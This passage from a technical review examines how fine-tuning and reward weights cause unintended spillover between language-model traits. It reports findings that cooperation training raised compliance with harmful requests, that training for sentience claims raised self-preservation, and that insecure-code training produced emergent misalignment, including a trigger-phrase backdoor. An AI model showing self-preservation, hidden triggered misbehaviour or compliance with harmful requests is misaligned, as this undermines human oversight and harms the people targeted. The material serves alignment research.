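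Soubki and colleagues report that their covariance estimates closely matched the measured changes. However, they used the covariance between the behaviour and ω, which is each answer's probability after an update divided by its probability before. With ω in place of exp(βr)/Z, the covariance identity holds exactly for any fixed score, reward and training method. Biologists know this identity as part of the Price equation, which describes how a trait's average changes between generations. The match shows that a developer can estimate these changes from samples, but not that anyone could have forecast them from the reward, because calculating ω requires the updated model.

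### Twenty-four traits and four ways to change them

Hunter, Terry and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution*, measured spillover among 24 traits, including sycophancy, power-seeking, cooperation, certainty and caring about the user. They increased one trait at a time in four ways:

- a system prompt that told the model to show the trait
- eight example answers in the prompt
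- supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on 50 example answers
- GRPO, with a language model's score for the trait as the reward

Hunter and colleagues used all four methods on Qwen3.5-9B, and three methods each on its base version and Nemotron-3-Super-120B. After each run, they tested the model on all 24 traits, with at least 100 questions per trait. GPT-5.6-luna scored the answers from 0 to 100. They converted these scores to log-odds, which stretches differences near the ends of the scale, and divided them by a standard deviation for each trait. This standard deviation included differences between prompts and between altered versions of the model, so it isn't the within-prompt standard deviation that the theory uses.

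There were 240 runs, one for each combination of trait, method and model. The analysis left out the 24 runs in which the target trait moved by less than 0.2 units in the intended direction. Another 21 successful SFT runs trained the models to show less of a trait.

Off-target changes were typically about a quarter as large as the on-target change (median ratio 0.27), and they tended to be larger when the on-target change was larger (rank correlation 0.45). Both results fit a linear model in which most traits are weakly correlated and stronger training increases all effects together, but they would also fit many other theories, because the ratio doesn't show whether a trait rose or fell.

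The signs and sizes of individual effects are more informative. Hunter and colleagues tried several ways of forecasting SFT spillover and calculated the rank correlation between each forecast and the measured effects. A correlation of 1 means the forecast put all the effects in the right order, and 0 means its order was unrelated to the measured one.

| Basis of the forecast | Rank correlation with SFT spillover |
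|---|---|
| The same SFT on the other models | 0.71 |
| A system prompt for the same trait | 0.58 |
| Average spillover from training other traits | 0.58 |
| GRPO for the same trait | 0.42 |
| Claude Opus 5.5's best forecasts | about 0.35 |
| SFT on text meant to show no particular trait | 0.34 |
| Correlations between similar traits in people | 0.32 |
| The model's forecast of its own changes | 0.24 |
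| The mirrored effect (of B on A, to predict A on B) | 0.18 |

The best forecast came from training a different model on the same examples. Spillover is therefore fairly reproducible, though part of the agreement may come from the shared examples. Asking a strong language model to reason about the experiment gave much less accurate forecasts.

### Why the table was not symmetric

The mirrored effect was the worst predictor of SFT spillover but a much better predictor of GRPO spillover, with a rank correlation of 0.56. Only results from GRPO on other models predicted GRPO spillover better, at 0.63. So the symmetry prediction mostly fails for SFT and has moderate support for reinforcement learning.

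Noise can't be the main reason for the failure, since a very noisy table would not agree so well with the tables for other models. A more likely reason is that SFT uses example answers instead of a reward, and most of the examples in this study came from Claude Sonnet 4.6. If the examples that show certainty are also blunt, the model can learn to be blunt, even if certainty and bluntness were uncorrelated in its own answers before training. Examples of bluntness may not be especially certain, so training for bluntness need not make the model more certain. Training for certainty did lower agreeableness by 2.2 units on average, one of the largest effects measured.

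In an experiment on an earlier version of the data, Hunter and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on answers from three other models that were not asked to show any trait. When the answers came from Qwen3-8B, the changes in Llama's traits correlated at 0.90 with the trait differences between Qwen and the original Llama. The correlation was 0.71 for GPT-4.1-mini and 0.38 for Nemotron, which was no better than chance. SFT can therefore transfer much of the character of the model that wrote the answers. A feature covariance matrix computed from the trained model's own answers does not capture this effect.

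GRPO is a fairer test because it rewards the model's own answers. But the first-order formula may be inaccurate for these runs because they made large changes to the model. Training continued for up to 15 updates, and stopped early only if the average reward stayed at 0.85 or more out of 1.

The test also compared the effects without dividing them by the on-target changes, which can make them look asymmetric even when the linear model is exactly right. For example, if two traits have a correlation of 0.3, and training on the first moves it by 2 units while training on the second moves it by 0.5, the spillovers are 0.6 and 0.15. However, dividing is unreliable when the on-target change is small. *Value Alignment Tax* (Chen and Shen, 2026) divides the change in each human value a model expresses, such as tradition or benevolence, by the change in the targeted value. In one test, prompting DeepSeek-V3.2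 to favour security raised its security score by only 0.02. An off-target change of 0.01, which could easily be noise, would then count as half the intended effect.

Chen and Shen's main results instead measure whether two values shift together from one scenario to another. This isn't the covariance of a base model's answers, so it can't test βΣw. Their formula also can't give a result below 1 if it includes each value's correlation with itself, but they report results between 0.09 and 0.16.

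Hunter and colleagues did not measure base-policy covariances either. Their results can therefore test whether spillover is symmetric, but not whether Σ predicts any particular effect. To test that, someone would need to sample several answers to each prompt before training, score every answer on all 24 traits, and compare the within-prompt correlations with the GRPO results. They could first normalise the table using the on-target effects from the existing runs.

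### Changes that happen whatever the target

Many traits moved in the same direction regardless of which trait was trained. Hunter and colleagues call this *drift*, and measure it as the average spillover onto a trait from training each of the others. For SFT on Qwen3.5-9B, drift raised the tendency to claim sentience by 0.72 and compliance with harmful requests by 0.56, and lowered caring about the user by 0.99.

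Drift can hide a symmetric relationship. Suppose training either of two traits raises the other by 0.3, but drift adds 0.7 to the first trait and subtracts 1.0 from the second. The measured spillovers are then +1.0 onto the first trait and −0.7 onto the second, so they have opposite signs even though the underlying effects are equal. Subtracting each column's average before comparing mirrored effects would be a better test of the linear model.

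Hunter and colleagues also trained each model on three datasets meant to show no particular trait, to test whether drift occurs without a target. On Qwen3.5-9B, this typically shifted traits about half as much as ordinary spillover did. Across the three models, these shifts had a rank correlation of 0.46 with drift, so some of the drift seems to come from fine-tuning itself.

Qwen3.5-9B is a chat model made by further training a base model, and it drifted mostly back towards that base model. Across the 24 traits, the drift had a rank correlation of 0.88 with the difference between the base and chat versions, or 0.72 after allowing for the tendency of extreme scores to move towards the middle. Fine-tuning on almost anything may therefore undo some of a chat model's earlier training.

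### Benign traits that raise harmful ones

Spillover from SFT is not reliably symmetric. Training models to be more honest and humble lowered narcissism by 0.59, but training them to be narcissistic lowered honesty and humility by only 0.08. Training for spitefulness raised power-seeking by 0.43, whereas training for power-seeking raised spitefulness by 0.12. A developer could train a test model to seek power, see which harmless traits rose with it, and avoid rewarding those traits in the real model, but because of this asymmetry the test would miss many problems.

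It is safer to train for the harmless trait and measure the harmful ones. The table shows some of the largest effects of this kind under SFT, averaged over the three models. Each effect was positive in every model.

| Trait trained | Harmful trait that rose | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Claiming to be sentient | Self-preservation | +1.10 |
| Cooperation | Compliance with harmful requests | +0.84 |
| Willingness to take risks | Compliance with harmful requests | +0.65 |
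| Cooperation | Punitiveness | +0.62 |
| Rule-based ethics | Self-preservation | +0.57 |
| Virtue ethics | Spitefulness | +0.56 |

The harmful requests were for help harming, sabotaging or retaliating against a particular person or group. Perhaps a model trained to cooperate becomes more willing to go along with any request. But drift alone raised compliance by 0.56 on Qwen3.5-9B, so much of the effect there may come from drift rather than cooperation training. Cooperation training also lowered caring about the user by 0.52, which is less than the average drift on the same model.

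Human psychology would have been a poor guide to these results. Cooperative people tend to be agreeable and not especially punitive, but training for cooperation lowered agreeableness and raised punitiveness. Some broader patterns did resemble human personality. Hunter and colleagues analysed 19 of the traits across all the methods and found three groups that tended to change together in every model. One included narcissism, power-seeking and sycophancy. In another, agreeableness and caring moved in the opposite direction to punitiveness. The third combined honesty, cooperation and rule-based ethics. The groups together accounted for about half of the variation. We would expect this if a few underlying features produced much of the spillover, but it doesn't show that those features are correlated in the base model's answers.

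The individual figures are uncertain because each combination had only one run. The scores also depend on a language model's judgement. A second judge, Claude Haiku 5.5, agreed well with the first on 1,200 answers, with a rank correlation of 0.92 overall and between 0.69 and 0.95 for individual traits. People made only spot checks. Some pairs, such as power-seeking and self-preservation, overlap in meaning, so part of the spillover between them is unsurprising. Hunter and colleagues rewrote or removed questions whose example answers differed on several unintended traits, which should have reduced this problem.

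### Emergent misalignment

The best-known case of unexpected spillover is *emergent misalignment*. Betley and colleagues fine-tuned chat models to write code with security flaws and found that the models also gave harmful answers to unrelated messages such as "I am bored". Hunter and colleagues describe further work in which models trained to write such code only after a trigger phrase were misaligned only when the trigger was present.

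The formula βΣw explains little of this. Replies to "I am bored" normally contain no code, so they don't differ in how much insecure code they contain. The spillover has to come from shared parameters. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, found some evidence for this in models with 32 billion parameters. Fine-tuning changed a model's activations in similar directions on the training prompts and on unrelated test prompts. The directions were more similar for test prompts whose activations had overlapped more with those of the training prompts before fine-tuning, at least at the last token of the prompt. This fits the rule that a training step carries over more to examples with similar gradients, although similar activations don't guarantee similar gradients.

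Zhang and colleagues also tried to predict which questions would get harmful answers. Using only a model's activations on each question before fine-tuning, they explained 20–50% of the variation in scores after fine-tuning. But they had to fit these predictions to the scores of models that had already been fine-tuned, so a developer could not apply them to a new training set straight away.

Models sometimes became broadly misaligned without training on harmful examples. Zhang and colleagues trained models on human answers to chemistry questions, using either the highest-voted or the lowest-voted answer to each question. Both datasets caused broad misalignment, but the lowest-voted answers caused more. Even the highest-voted answers could have caused it by making the models forget earlier safety training, which would be similar to the drift in Qwen3.5-9B.

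### Predicting how far a behaviour spreads

In *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026) studied how far a behaviour trained in one domain spreads to others. They took five models with 7 to 14 billion parameters, from the Qwen, Llama, OLMo and Falcon Mamba families, and fine-tuned them to give unsafe advice about medicine or extreme sports, or to be sycophantic about law or medicine. They then measured how often each model showed the trained behaviour in other domains, such as DIY or financial advice.

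They used the *probit* of each rate, which converts a percentage into a number of standard deviations on a normal curve. A rate of 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1 and 16% becomes about −1. For each pair of domains, they fitted

probit(rate in new domain) ≈ a + b · probit(rate in training domain)

The same line roughly fitted all five models, as well as different learning rates, training lengths and dataset sizes. In the main results, each of the 14 lines explained at least 90% of the variation. To test the lines' predictions, Mukherjee and colleagues fitted the line to all but one model, then predicted that model's rates. For sycophancy, this typically explained 94% of the variation. For unsafe advice, it explained 67%, and some models did not fit well. For example, when OLMo was trained on sports advice, its slope for medical advice was 0.16, compared with 0.39 to 0.66 for the other models.

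A simple linear model would produce lines like these. Suppose a model gives unsafe advice whenever some normally distributed score exceeds a threshold, and training raises the average score in each domain by an amount proportional to β. The probit of each domain's rate of unsafe advice then rises in proportion to β, and the slope b is the ratio of the two rises. Changing the learning rate or the length of training moves a model along the line without changing its slope. However, Mukherjee and colleagues did not measure such a score.

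Another of their results is harder to explain in terms of the base policy. They trained only three consecutive layers of each model at a time, and found that unsafe advice spread less when the layers were closer to the output. When they trained on medical advice, the slope for DIY advice was 0.63 with the first three layers and 0.37 with the last three. Suppose training raises the rate of unsafe medical advice from 16% to 84%, and the rate of unsafe DIY advice starts at 5%. The DIY rate would rise to about 35% with the first three layers and 18% with the last three.

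The base policy gives the same answers whichever layers the developer then trains, so Σ is the same in both cases and the difference in slope must come from how training changes the parameters. Training the last layers gave a lower slope in all ten domain pairs for unsafe advice and in 48 of 50 comparisons within individual models. Common ways of restraining training had much less effect. For Qwen2.5-14B, the slope varied by at most 0.13 when Mukherjee and colleagues changed the weight decay or used LoRA, which trains a small set of added parameters.

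Sycophancy was about as common in new domains as in the training domain, whichever layers were trained. So training the last layers may limit the spread of some behaviours but not others.

### Directions in the network

A *persona vector* is a direction in a model's activations that corresponds to a trait. Adding the vector while the model writes an answer strengthens the trait. Chen and colleagues introduced the method in 2025, and Mukherjee and colleagues cite that work as evidence that a shift in activations towards such a direction can predict a change in behaviour. The size of the shift is the projection of the change in activations onto the vector, which is an inner product. But measuring the shift requires the fine-tuned model, so on its own this measurement can't forecast the effects of a reward before training.

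The directions seem fairly stable. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) reports that vectors extracted early in the pretraining of OLMo-3-7B could still change the behaviour of the finished chat model. This shows that adding a vector can strengthen a trait, but training the trait might also change the network in other ways.

In an earlier version of their experiment, Hunter and colleagues compared the directions in which 24 SFT runs had moved a model's activations. If opposite traits corresponded to opposite directions, some pairs of directions should have had negative cosines. All 276 cosines were positive, between 0.09 and 0.84. The runs shared a shift that made up about half the length of each direction. Even after they removed this shift, the directions for pairs of traits that tended to move in opposite ways in the model's behaviour were no more opposed than those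 for random pairs.

*Subliminal learning* gives a cleaner view of how traits spread, because the training data don't mention the trait. A teacher model is told, for example, that it loves emerald, and then writes lists of numbers. A student model trained on these lists can start to prefer emerald too. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (Zhao and Zhong, 2026) measured how training on each teacher's output changed the log-probability of 30 possible answers, such as colours or cities. The teacher and student always started as the same model.

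The log-probabilities of similar answers tended to rise together, as the inner-product rule for log-linear policies suggests. In 678 of 900 cases, some other answer gained more than the teacher's favoured answer, and in 508 of those it belonged to the same group, such as another shade of green. With a teacher that favoured vermilion, the student's log-probability for "red" rose by 10.89 and for "vermilion" by 0.16. This can happen in a log-linear policy if "red" has the same distinctive features as "vermilion" but to a greater degree.

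Zhao and Zhong then looked for measurements of the original model that would predict the table. Before comparing, they subtracted the row and column averages to remove drift and differences in overall strength. Their most successful measurement used the teacher's instruction to love emerald. They recorded how this instruction changed the activations just before the model wrote any numbers, added a fraction of that change to the model's activations when it was asked for its favourite colour, and noted which answers became more likely. In twelve settings, the correlation between this measurement and the actual transfer ranged from 0.35 to 0.81.

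Another measure compared how two teachers' instructions changed the probabilities of the numbers. This measure is symmetric by definition, and its correlation with transfer was 0.28 to 0.72, so much of the transfer was apparently symmetric in some settings. These correlations include each trait's effect on itself, which may make them higher than they would be for spillover alone.

The predictions were worst early in training, although small-step formulas should be most accurate then. With self-effects excluded, the correlation between the activation measurement and transfer between colours rose from 0.15 early in training to 0.74 at the end. The early changes were nearly the same for all teachers. The model started with a strong preference for blue, which had fallen for 29 of the 30 teachers by step 43. Effects specific to each colour became clear only later.

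### Warmth and accuracy

Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026), in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, studied warmth and accuracy, two traits that developers may want together. They had chatbot answers from real conversations rewritten to sound warmer while keeping the same content. They then used SFT on the rewritten answers to train five models, from Llama-8b to GPT-4o, and compared them with the original models on questions with verifiable answers.

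| Test | Increase in error rate (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Medical knowledge (MedQA) | 8.6 |
| Common misconceptions (TruthfulQA) | 8.4 |
| Conspiracy theories and disinformation | 5.4 |
| General knowledge (TriviaQA) | 4.9 |

Training models for warmth raised their error rate by an average of 7.4 percentage points, after adjusting for differences between tests and models. The increase was 11.9 points when the user expressed sadness, 11 points when the user stated a false belief, and 5.2 points when the user expressed admiration for the model. In the linear picture, warmth would be negatively correlated with accuracy, more strongly for some groups of prompts than for others.

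Ibrahim and colleagues ruled out several simpler explanations. The warm models gave shorter answers, but adjusting for length reduced the average increase only to 7.0 points. The models also did about as well as before on standard knowledge and mathematics tests, except that the smallest model lost 8.6 points on one test. They refused harmful requests about as often as before, so a general loss of earlier safety training seems unlikely.

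They also trained three of the models on the same conversations with the answers rewritten to be cold and direct. If the linear model were right and the training steps similar in size, this should have reduced errors by about as much as warmth increased them. Llama-70b did improve slightly, but Qwen-32b and GPT-4o stayed close to their original accuracy. The comparison isn't exact, since the cold answers were also meant to be concise and may have differed in other ways, but it does show that fine-tuning on these conversations doesn't by itself make models less accurate.

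Like the other SFT experiments, this one used no reward and measured no base-policy covariances. A test without training gives some indirect evidence about these covariances. When Ibrahim and colleagues told three of the original models to be warm, the models often became less accurate, though the drops were smaller and less consistent than after fine-tuning. When the prompt included a false belief, accuracy fell by up to 14 points for Qwen-32b and 12 for Llama-70b. So at least some of the trade-off existed before training. The linear model also predicts that rewarding accuracy would make answers colder, but the experiment did not test this.

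## Preferences that a weighted sum cannot express

The mismatches described so far between the linear account and measured behaviour come from how training changes a model. A linear reward can also be wrong before training starts, because some preferences don't fit any choice of weights.

### A helpful answer to a harmful request

People usually prefer a helpful answer to a refusal. But if someone asks how to poison a neighbour's dog, the refusal is better. The table gives invented scores for the four cases.

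| Invented scores | Harmless request | Harmful request |
|---|---|---|
| The answer refuses | 0 | 1 |
| The answer helps | 2 | −3 |

Let h be 1 if the answer helps and 0 if it refuses, and let k be 1 if the request is harmful and 0 if it is not. When h goes from 0 to 1, a weighted sum of these features plus a constant changes by the same amount whether or not the request is harmful. In the table, helping adds 2 points in the first column and subtracts 4 in the second, so no choice of weights and constant can reproduce it. A weighted sum can fit a two-by-two table only if the table's two diagonals have the same total, and here the totals are −3 and 3.

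A product term solves the problem:

r = 2h + k − 6hk

This gives all four scores exactly. The product hk has its own weight and its own row in the feature covariance matrix, like any other feature, so the formula βΣw still applies. But the weight of 2 on h is now the value of helping with harmless requests only.

A single weight on helping cannot favour both helping with harmless requests and refusing harmful ones, so it gets one kind of request wrong. Li and colleagues trained an ordinary safety reward model that usually preferred refusals even when the request was harmless, much as if it had a single negative weight on helping.

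The product is often already inside a feature. Suppose a model reads the prompt and the answer together and gives a low harmlessness score only when the answer helps with a harmful request. A weighted sum of helpfulness and harmlessness can then rank the answers correctly in both columns if harmlessness has enough weight, because the harmlessness score already contains the interaction.

### When excellence pays for failure

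A weighted sum also lets a very good score on one feature make up for a very bad score on another. Maura-Rivero, Nagpal and colleagues (2025) object to this in *Utility-inspired Reward Transformations Improve Reinforcement Learning Training of Language Models*. They also object that a sum rewards improving a feature that is already good as much as improving one that is unacceptably bad. They illustrate the first problem with a user in a county jail who asks about common ways to escape. One answer suggests destroying the building and the people in it, while another mentions a broken window and warns about harm. The first answer is dangerously harmful, but its higher helpfulness score gives it the same total as the second.

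Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, derived a remedy from the Bradley-Terry model. (This is a different group from the Wang and colleagues who built ArmoRM.) They call an answer good if a person would prefer it to a chosen reference answer. If the reference answer has reward r_ref(x), the probability that an answer is good is σ(r(x, y) − r_ref(x)), where σ is the logistic function. They want a policy that multiplies each output's base probability by this probability raised to the power β. The KL-penalised policy for a reward u multiplies it by exp(βu), so the two policies are the same if

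u(x, y) = log σ(r(x, y) − r_ref(x))

This *log-sigmoid* reward is nearly linear for answers far below the reference and nearly flat for answers far above it. An answer 3 points below the reference gets −3.05, an answer level with it gets −0.69, and an answer 3 points above it gets −0.05. Suppose one answer beats the reference 99% of the time and another 99.9%. At β = 1, training multiplies the odds of the second answer relative to the first by about 10 with the raw reward and by about 1.01 with the log-sigmoid reward.

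For several properties, such as helpfulness and harmlessness, Wang and colleagues add up the transformed rewards:

u(x, y) = log σ(r₁ − r₁,ref) + log σ(r₂ − r₂,ref) + …

A sum of logarithms is the logarithm of a product, so if the judgements about different properties are independent for a given prompt and answer, the transformed sum u is the log-probability that the answer is good on every property (a logical AND). In the paper's example, one answer beats the reference 90% of the time on each of two properties, while another does so 45% of the time on the first and 99% on the second. Their raw rewards add up to the same total, but their probabilities of being good on both properties are 0.81 and about 0.45. At β = 1, training on the transformed sum therefore favours the balanced answer by a factor of about 1.8.

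The independence assumption can fail. If two reward models measure the same thing, an answer with a 50% chance of being good on one has a 50% chance of being good on both, but multiplying the two probabilities gives 25%. Multiplying therefore counts the same failure twice when rewards are duplicated, as an ordinary sum would.

Near any one answer, the transformed reward still behaves like a weighted sum, but the weights vary from answer to answer. The slope of log σ is the probability that the answer loses to the reference. A small improvement in a property therefore adds 1% of what it would add to the raw reward if the answer already wins 99% of the time, and 50% if the answer is level with the reference. The covariance formula for small training steps still holds with u as the reward, but no single w describes u for all answers.

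Wang and colleagues tested the method on a very small version of Google's PaLM 2, using Anthropic's data on helpfulness and harmlessness. An answer counted as a win if it beat the original model's median on both properties. The transformed sum won more often than the best of nine weighted sums of raw rewards, both with reinforcement learning and with best-of-N selection for N up to 191. Its answers also more often had similar scores on the two rewards. The gain appeared even with weak training, which gave the model little chance to exploit errors in the reward models, so Wang and colleagues attribute it mainly to the AND effect. But the judge was a larger reward model trained on the same preference data, so it may have shared some of those errors.

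The method depends on a sensible reference score for each prompt. For harmlessness, Wang and colleagues used the score of a stock refusal such as "I can't answer that". For helpfulness alone, they used an estimate of the 85th-percentile score among the original model's answers to the prompt. A reference of 0 for every prompt gave worse results than the raw reward. Comparisons between answers to the same prompt don't determine a reward's overall level, so a score of 0 may be excellent for one prompt and poor for another.

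### A threshold with a steeper penalty

Maura-Rivero and colleagues take their transformation from economics, where the *Inada conditions* describe a person who values each extra unit of a good less, the more of it they have. For a reward r with an acceptable threshold τ, the transformed reward is

- b · (r − τ) if r is at or below τ
- [(r − τ + 1)^(1−γ) − 1] / (1 − γ) if r is above τ, or log(r − τ + 1) when γ = 1

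The number b sets the penalty for falling below the threshold, and γ sets how quickly further gains above it lose value. After a small search, they chose b = 2, γ = 1 and τ = 0. They transformed only the harmlessness reward and added the helpfulness reward unchanged.

The next table applies both methods to two invented answers, with references and thresholds of 0.

| Invented answer | Helpfulness | Harmlessness | Plain sum | Log-sigmoid sum | Harmlessness transformed, b = 2 |
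|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very helpful but harmful | 4 | −2 | 2 | −2.15 | 0 |
| Fairly good on both | 1 | 1 | 2 | −0.63 | 1.69 |

Both methods break the tie in favour of the second answer, but only the log-sigmoid sum comes close to enforcing a minimum standard. Once an answer matches the reference on helpfulness, further helpfulness can add at most 0.69 to the log-sigmoid sum. In the last column, helpfulness still counts in full, so if the first answer's helpfulness rose from 4 to 6, its total would be 2 and it would win despite the harm.

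Maura-Rivero and colleagues trained Gemma 2B, a model with 2 billion parameters, and used a larger Gemma model to compare Gemma 2B's answers with those of a model trained on the plain sum. In the table, the preference rate counts a tie as half a win, and the win rate excludes ties.

| Version | Harmlessness preference | Harmlessness win rate | Harmlessness ties | Helpfulness preference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
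| b = 2, γ = 1 (chosen) | 0.61 | 0.75 | 55% | 0.52 |
| b = 1, γ = 1 (no extra penalty) | 0.57 | 0.88 | 82% | 0.27 |
| b = 2, γ = 0 (no diminishing returns) | 0.57 | 0.65 | 52% | 0.59 |

The win rate of 0.75 excludes ties, which made up 55% of the harmlessness comparisons, so the chosen version won only about a third of all comparisons and lost about a ninth. Removing the diminishing returns made answers slightly less harmless and more helpful, while removing the steeper penalty made the model avoid questions so often that its helpfulness collapsed. The results therefore support the steeper penalty more than the diminishing returns. The collapse is hard to explain from the formula, because the version without the steeper penalty never rewards an improvement in harmlessness more than the plain sum does.

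The comparison also tested the plain sum only with equal weights on the two rewards, so it doesn't show whether doubling the weight on harmlessness would have worked as well. Wang and colleagues' comparison with nine weightings is stronger evidence that a transformation can do something that reweighting can't.

### Weights that depend on the prompt

How much a feature matters can depend on the question. When a user asks for a fact, correctness should matter more than agreement. When a user asks for encouragement before an exam, a supportive tone may matter more. ArmoRM, the reward model with 19 heads, handles such differences with a *gating network*, which reads the prompt and gives each head a weight. The reward has the form

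r(x, y) = w(x) · φ(x, y)

All answers to one prompt share the same weights, so the reward is linear in the features for each prompt, but not necessarily across prompts. Suppose the weights on correctness and agreement are (2, 1) for a factual question and (1, 2) for a request for encouragement. An answer that is correct but disagrees with the user should score higher than one that is wrong but agrees when the prompt is the factual question, and lower when it is the request for encouragement. No single weight vector can produce both rankings, because the first requires a larger weight on correctness and the second requires a larger weight on agreement.

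For small training steps, the formula becomes βΣ(x)w(x), which a developer has to calculate for each prompt before averaging. In the invented example, suppose the two kinds of prompt are equally common, and the correlation between correctness and agreement is 0.5 for factual questions and −0.5 for requests for encouragement. Training then raises average correctness by 1.25β and average agreement by 1.75β. Multiplying the average weights by the average covariance matrix would wrongly give 1.5β for both.

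Prompt-dependent weights are a flexible kind of product term. The formula 2h + k − 6hk can be written as (2 − 6k)h + k, so helping has a weight of 2 when the request is harmless (k = 0) and −4 when it is harmful (k = 1). A gate that can only give non-negative weights can't penalise helping directly, but it can move weight to a head that gives helpful answers to harmful requests a low score.

Gating can't express an interaction between two properties of the answer. For example, confidence makes a correct answer better and a wrong answer worse. A model may give both kinds of answer to the same prompt, so confidence would need a positive weight for one and a negative weight for the other.

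### Measuring what the weights miss

The additivity test described earlier checks a weighted sum against people's choices. When a reward model already gives numerical scores, we can also measure directly how far it is from a weighted sum. For each prompt, subtract the average reward and the average of each feature. Then find the weights that minimise the average squared error, E[(r − w · φ)²]. This *projection* of the reward on the features has the solution

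w = Σ⁻¹ Cov(φ, r)

with both covariances averaged over prompts. What remains, e = r − w · φ, is the *residual*.

The residual e has zero average covariance with every feature, so βΣw = β Cov(φ, r). The projected weights therefore correctly predict the first-order change in the average of every listed feature, even if the true reward r is far from linear. For a behaviour g outside the list, the prediction omits the term β Cov(g, e).

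This missing term can be important even when the residual looks small. Suppose 1% of requests are harmful, the scores are the invented ones from the start of this section, and the base policy helps with half of each kind of request. If helping is the only feature, its projected weight is 0.99 × 2 − 0.01 × 4 = 1.94. This linear reward accounts for 91% of the variance in reward among answers to the same prompt, and it correctly predicts that helping will become more common overall. But it also predicts that the model will help more with harmful requests, when the true reward trains it to help less. Checking the residuals on harmful requests separately would reveal the error.

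Rupf, Bagatella and colleagues (2025), in *Optimistic Task Inference for Behavior Foundation Models*, used a residual to test how much nonlinearity matters in control tasks. Their models control simulated bodies, such as a two-legged walker and a cheetah. The models are trained in advance to have a policy for every reward that is linear in 50 features. Given a new reward, the standard method projects it onto the features and uses the policy for the resulting weights.

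For the cheetah, Rupf and colleagues trained a small network to predict the residual, e, and used the reward w · φ + α · e. This reward is linear at α = 0 and approximately the original at α = 1, while larger values exaggerate the nonlinear part. They compared learning the weights from the rewards received over ten episodes with fitting them to 50,000 states with known rewards. As the nonlinear part grew, the first method did slightly worse relative to the second on some tasks. However, the results were noisy, and raising α could also change the overall size of the reward.

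Their theoretical result is clearer. When the reward is linear, their upper bound on the total loss from learning the weights grows roughly as √n over n episodes, so the average loss per episode shrinks towards zero. If the reward is not exactly linear, the bound gains a term proportional to n, so more experience may not remove the error. These are control tasks, so the numbers are not estimates for language models, but the projection needs only a list of scores and features.

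### Richer features and their price

Adding features can make the reward in each of these examples linear. Including the product hk as a feature makes the reward for harmful requests linear, and the log-sigmoid reward is a sum if log σ(r₁ − r₁,ref) and log σ(r₂ − r₂,ref) are the features. If a gate's weights are linear in some properties of the prompt, the gated reward is linear in the products of those properties with the features. Any reward becomes linear if every output has its own feature.

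Another defence of linear rewards is a theorem by Kleinberg and Raghavan. In their model, whenever some monotone reward makes a division of effort optimal, some linear reward does too. Both transformations in this section are monotone in the rewards they combine. Under the theorem's assumptions, suitable weights could therefore make optimal any behaviour these transformations produce, though the right weights may differ between prompts and be hard to find. The theorem doesn't cover the harmful-request example, where the reward isn't monotone because more help can lower it.

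Richer features require more data and make the weights harder to interpret. ArmoRM's 19 scores form 171 pairs, so adding the product of each pair would give 190 features. Under the bound that Zhu and colleagues proved, ten times as many features require about ten times as many comparisons for the same guarantee. Each original score would appear in 19 terms, and the effect of raising it would depend on the other 18 scores. Including all possible products of 19 yes-or-no features would give more than 500,000 terms.

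### Preferences that no single score represents

A weighted sum cannot express some preferences, no matter how many features we add. Suppose three people rank three answers, and each person cares about only one feature.

| What the rater cares about (invented) | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness | A | B | C |
| Agreement | B | C | A |
| Brevity | C | A | B |

Each person's ranking follows from a linear reward with a single non-zero weight. But two of the three people prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A, so pooling their choices produces a *Condorcet cycle*, in which every answer loses to another.

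Under the Bradley-Terry model, a win probability of 2/3 requires a reward difference of log 2, about 0.69. The three differences, r(A) − r(B), r(B) − r(C) and r(C) − r(A), would therefore have to add up to 3 log 2, about 2.08. But they always add up to zero, because each reward is added once and subtracted once. The best-fitting reward gives all three answers the same score and predicts 50% for every comparison, so training on this reward leaves the model's choice among them unchanged.

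Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026), in *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning*, use a cycle with these probabilities to study what richer features do. They measure a reward's *excess loss*, which is how much worse it predicts people's choices than the true pooled probabilities would. Let p be the true probability for a pair of answers, and p̃ the average of p over all pairs that have the same feature values. Dong and colleagues prove that

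excess loss = E[KL(p ‖ p̃)] + E[KL(p̃ ‖ σ(r(x, y) − r(x, y′)))]

The first term, the *embedding loss*, is the loss that occurs because the reward model's features don't distinguish between some answers. The second, the *agreement cost*, is how badly the reward fits the probabilities that remain.

In the example, the three answers have the feature values A = (1, 0), B = (0, 1) and C = (1, 1). With only the first feature, A and C look the same, and p̃ is 1/2 for every pair. Equal rewards fit this perfectly, so the whole excess loss, about 0.057 for each comparison of two different answers, is embedding loss. Adding the second feature makes all three answers distinguishable, which removes the embedding loss. But the preferences among them form a cycle, so the same 0.057 becomes agreement cost and the predictions do not improve.

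Dong and colleagues also prove a lower bound on the excess loss, for rewards whose predictions are no more extreme than p̃. The bound has two parts. The first is twice the average squared difference between p and p̃, which never rises as features make finer distinctions. The second grows with the probability that three random answers form a cycle. They prove that a lower bound on the second part never falls as features are added, but they do not prove that the agreement cost itself always rises. They derive a similar result for DPO.

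They then tested the theory on artificial data, ratings of jokes, rankings of sushi and people's judgements of chatbot answers. As the features became richer, the embedding loss fell and the agreement cost rose. The sum of the two was often lowest at an intermediate number of features, which they take as evidence that features can be too rich.

Richer features can't raise the lowest achievable excess loss if they keep every distinction the coarser ones made, because every reward that was available before is still available. If the measured total rises, there must be another cause, such as incomplete fitting or a restriction on which rewards are allowed. Cycles limit how much richer features can help, but they don't by themselves make the best reward worse.

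Giving each person separate weights, as Barreto and colleagues do, would represent the invented example perfectly, because none of the three raters has cyclic preferences. But a developer who trains one model for all three would still have to decide whose weights to use.

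## Why predictions fail as optimisation continues

The first-order forecast, βΣw, can mispredict the side effects of training even if a weighted sum captures exactly what people want. It describes a small step away from the base policy, and real training goes much further. It also assumes that the training algorithm applies the weights the developer chose and that the scores measure the same properties throughout training.

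### Rare outputs with very high rewards

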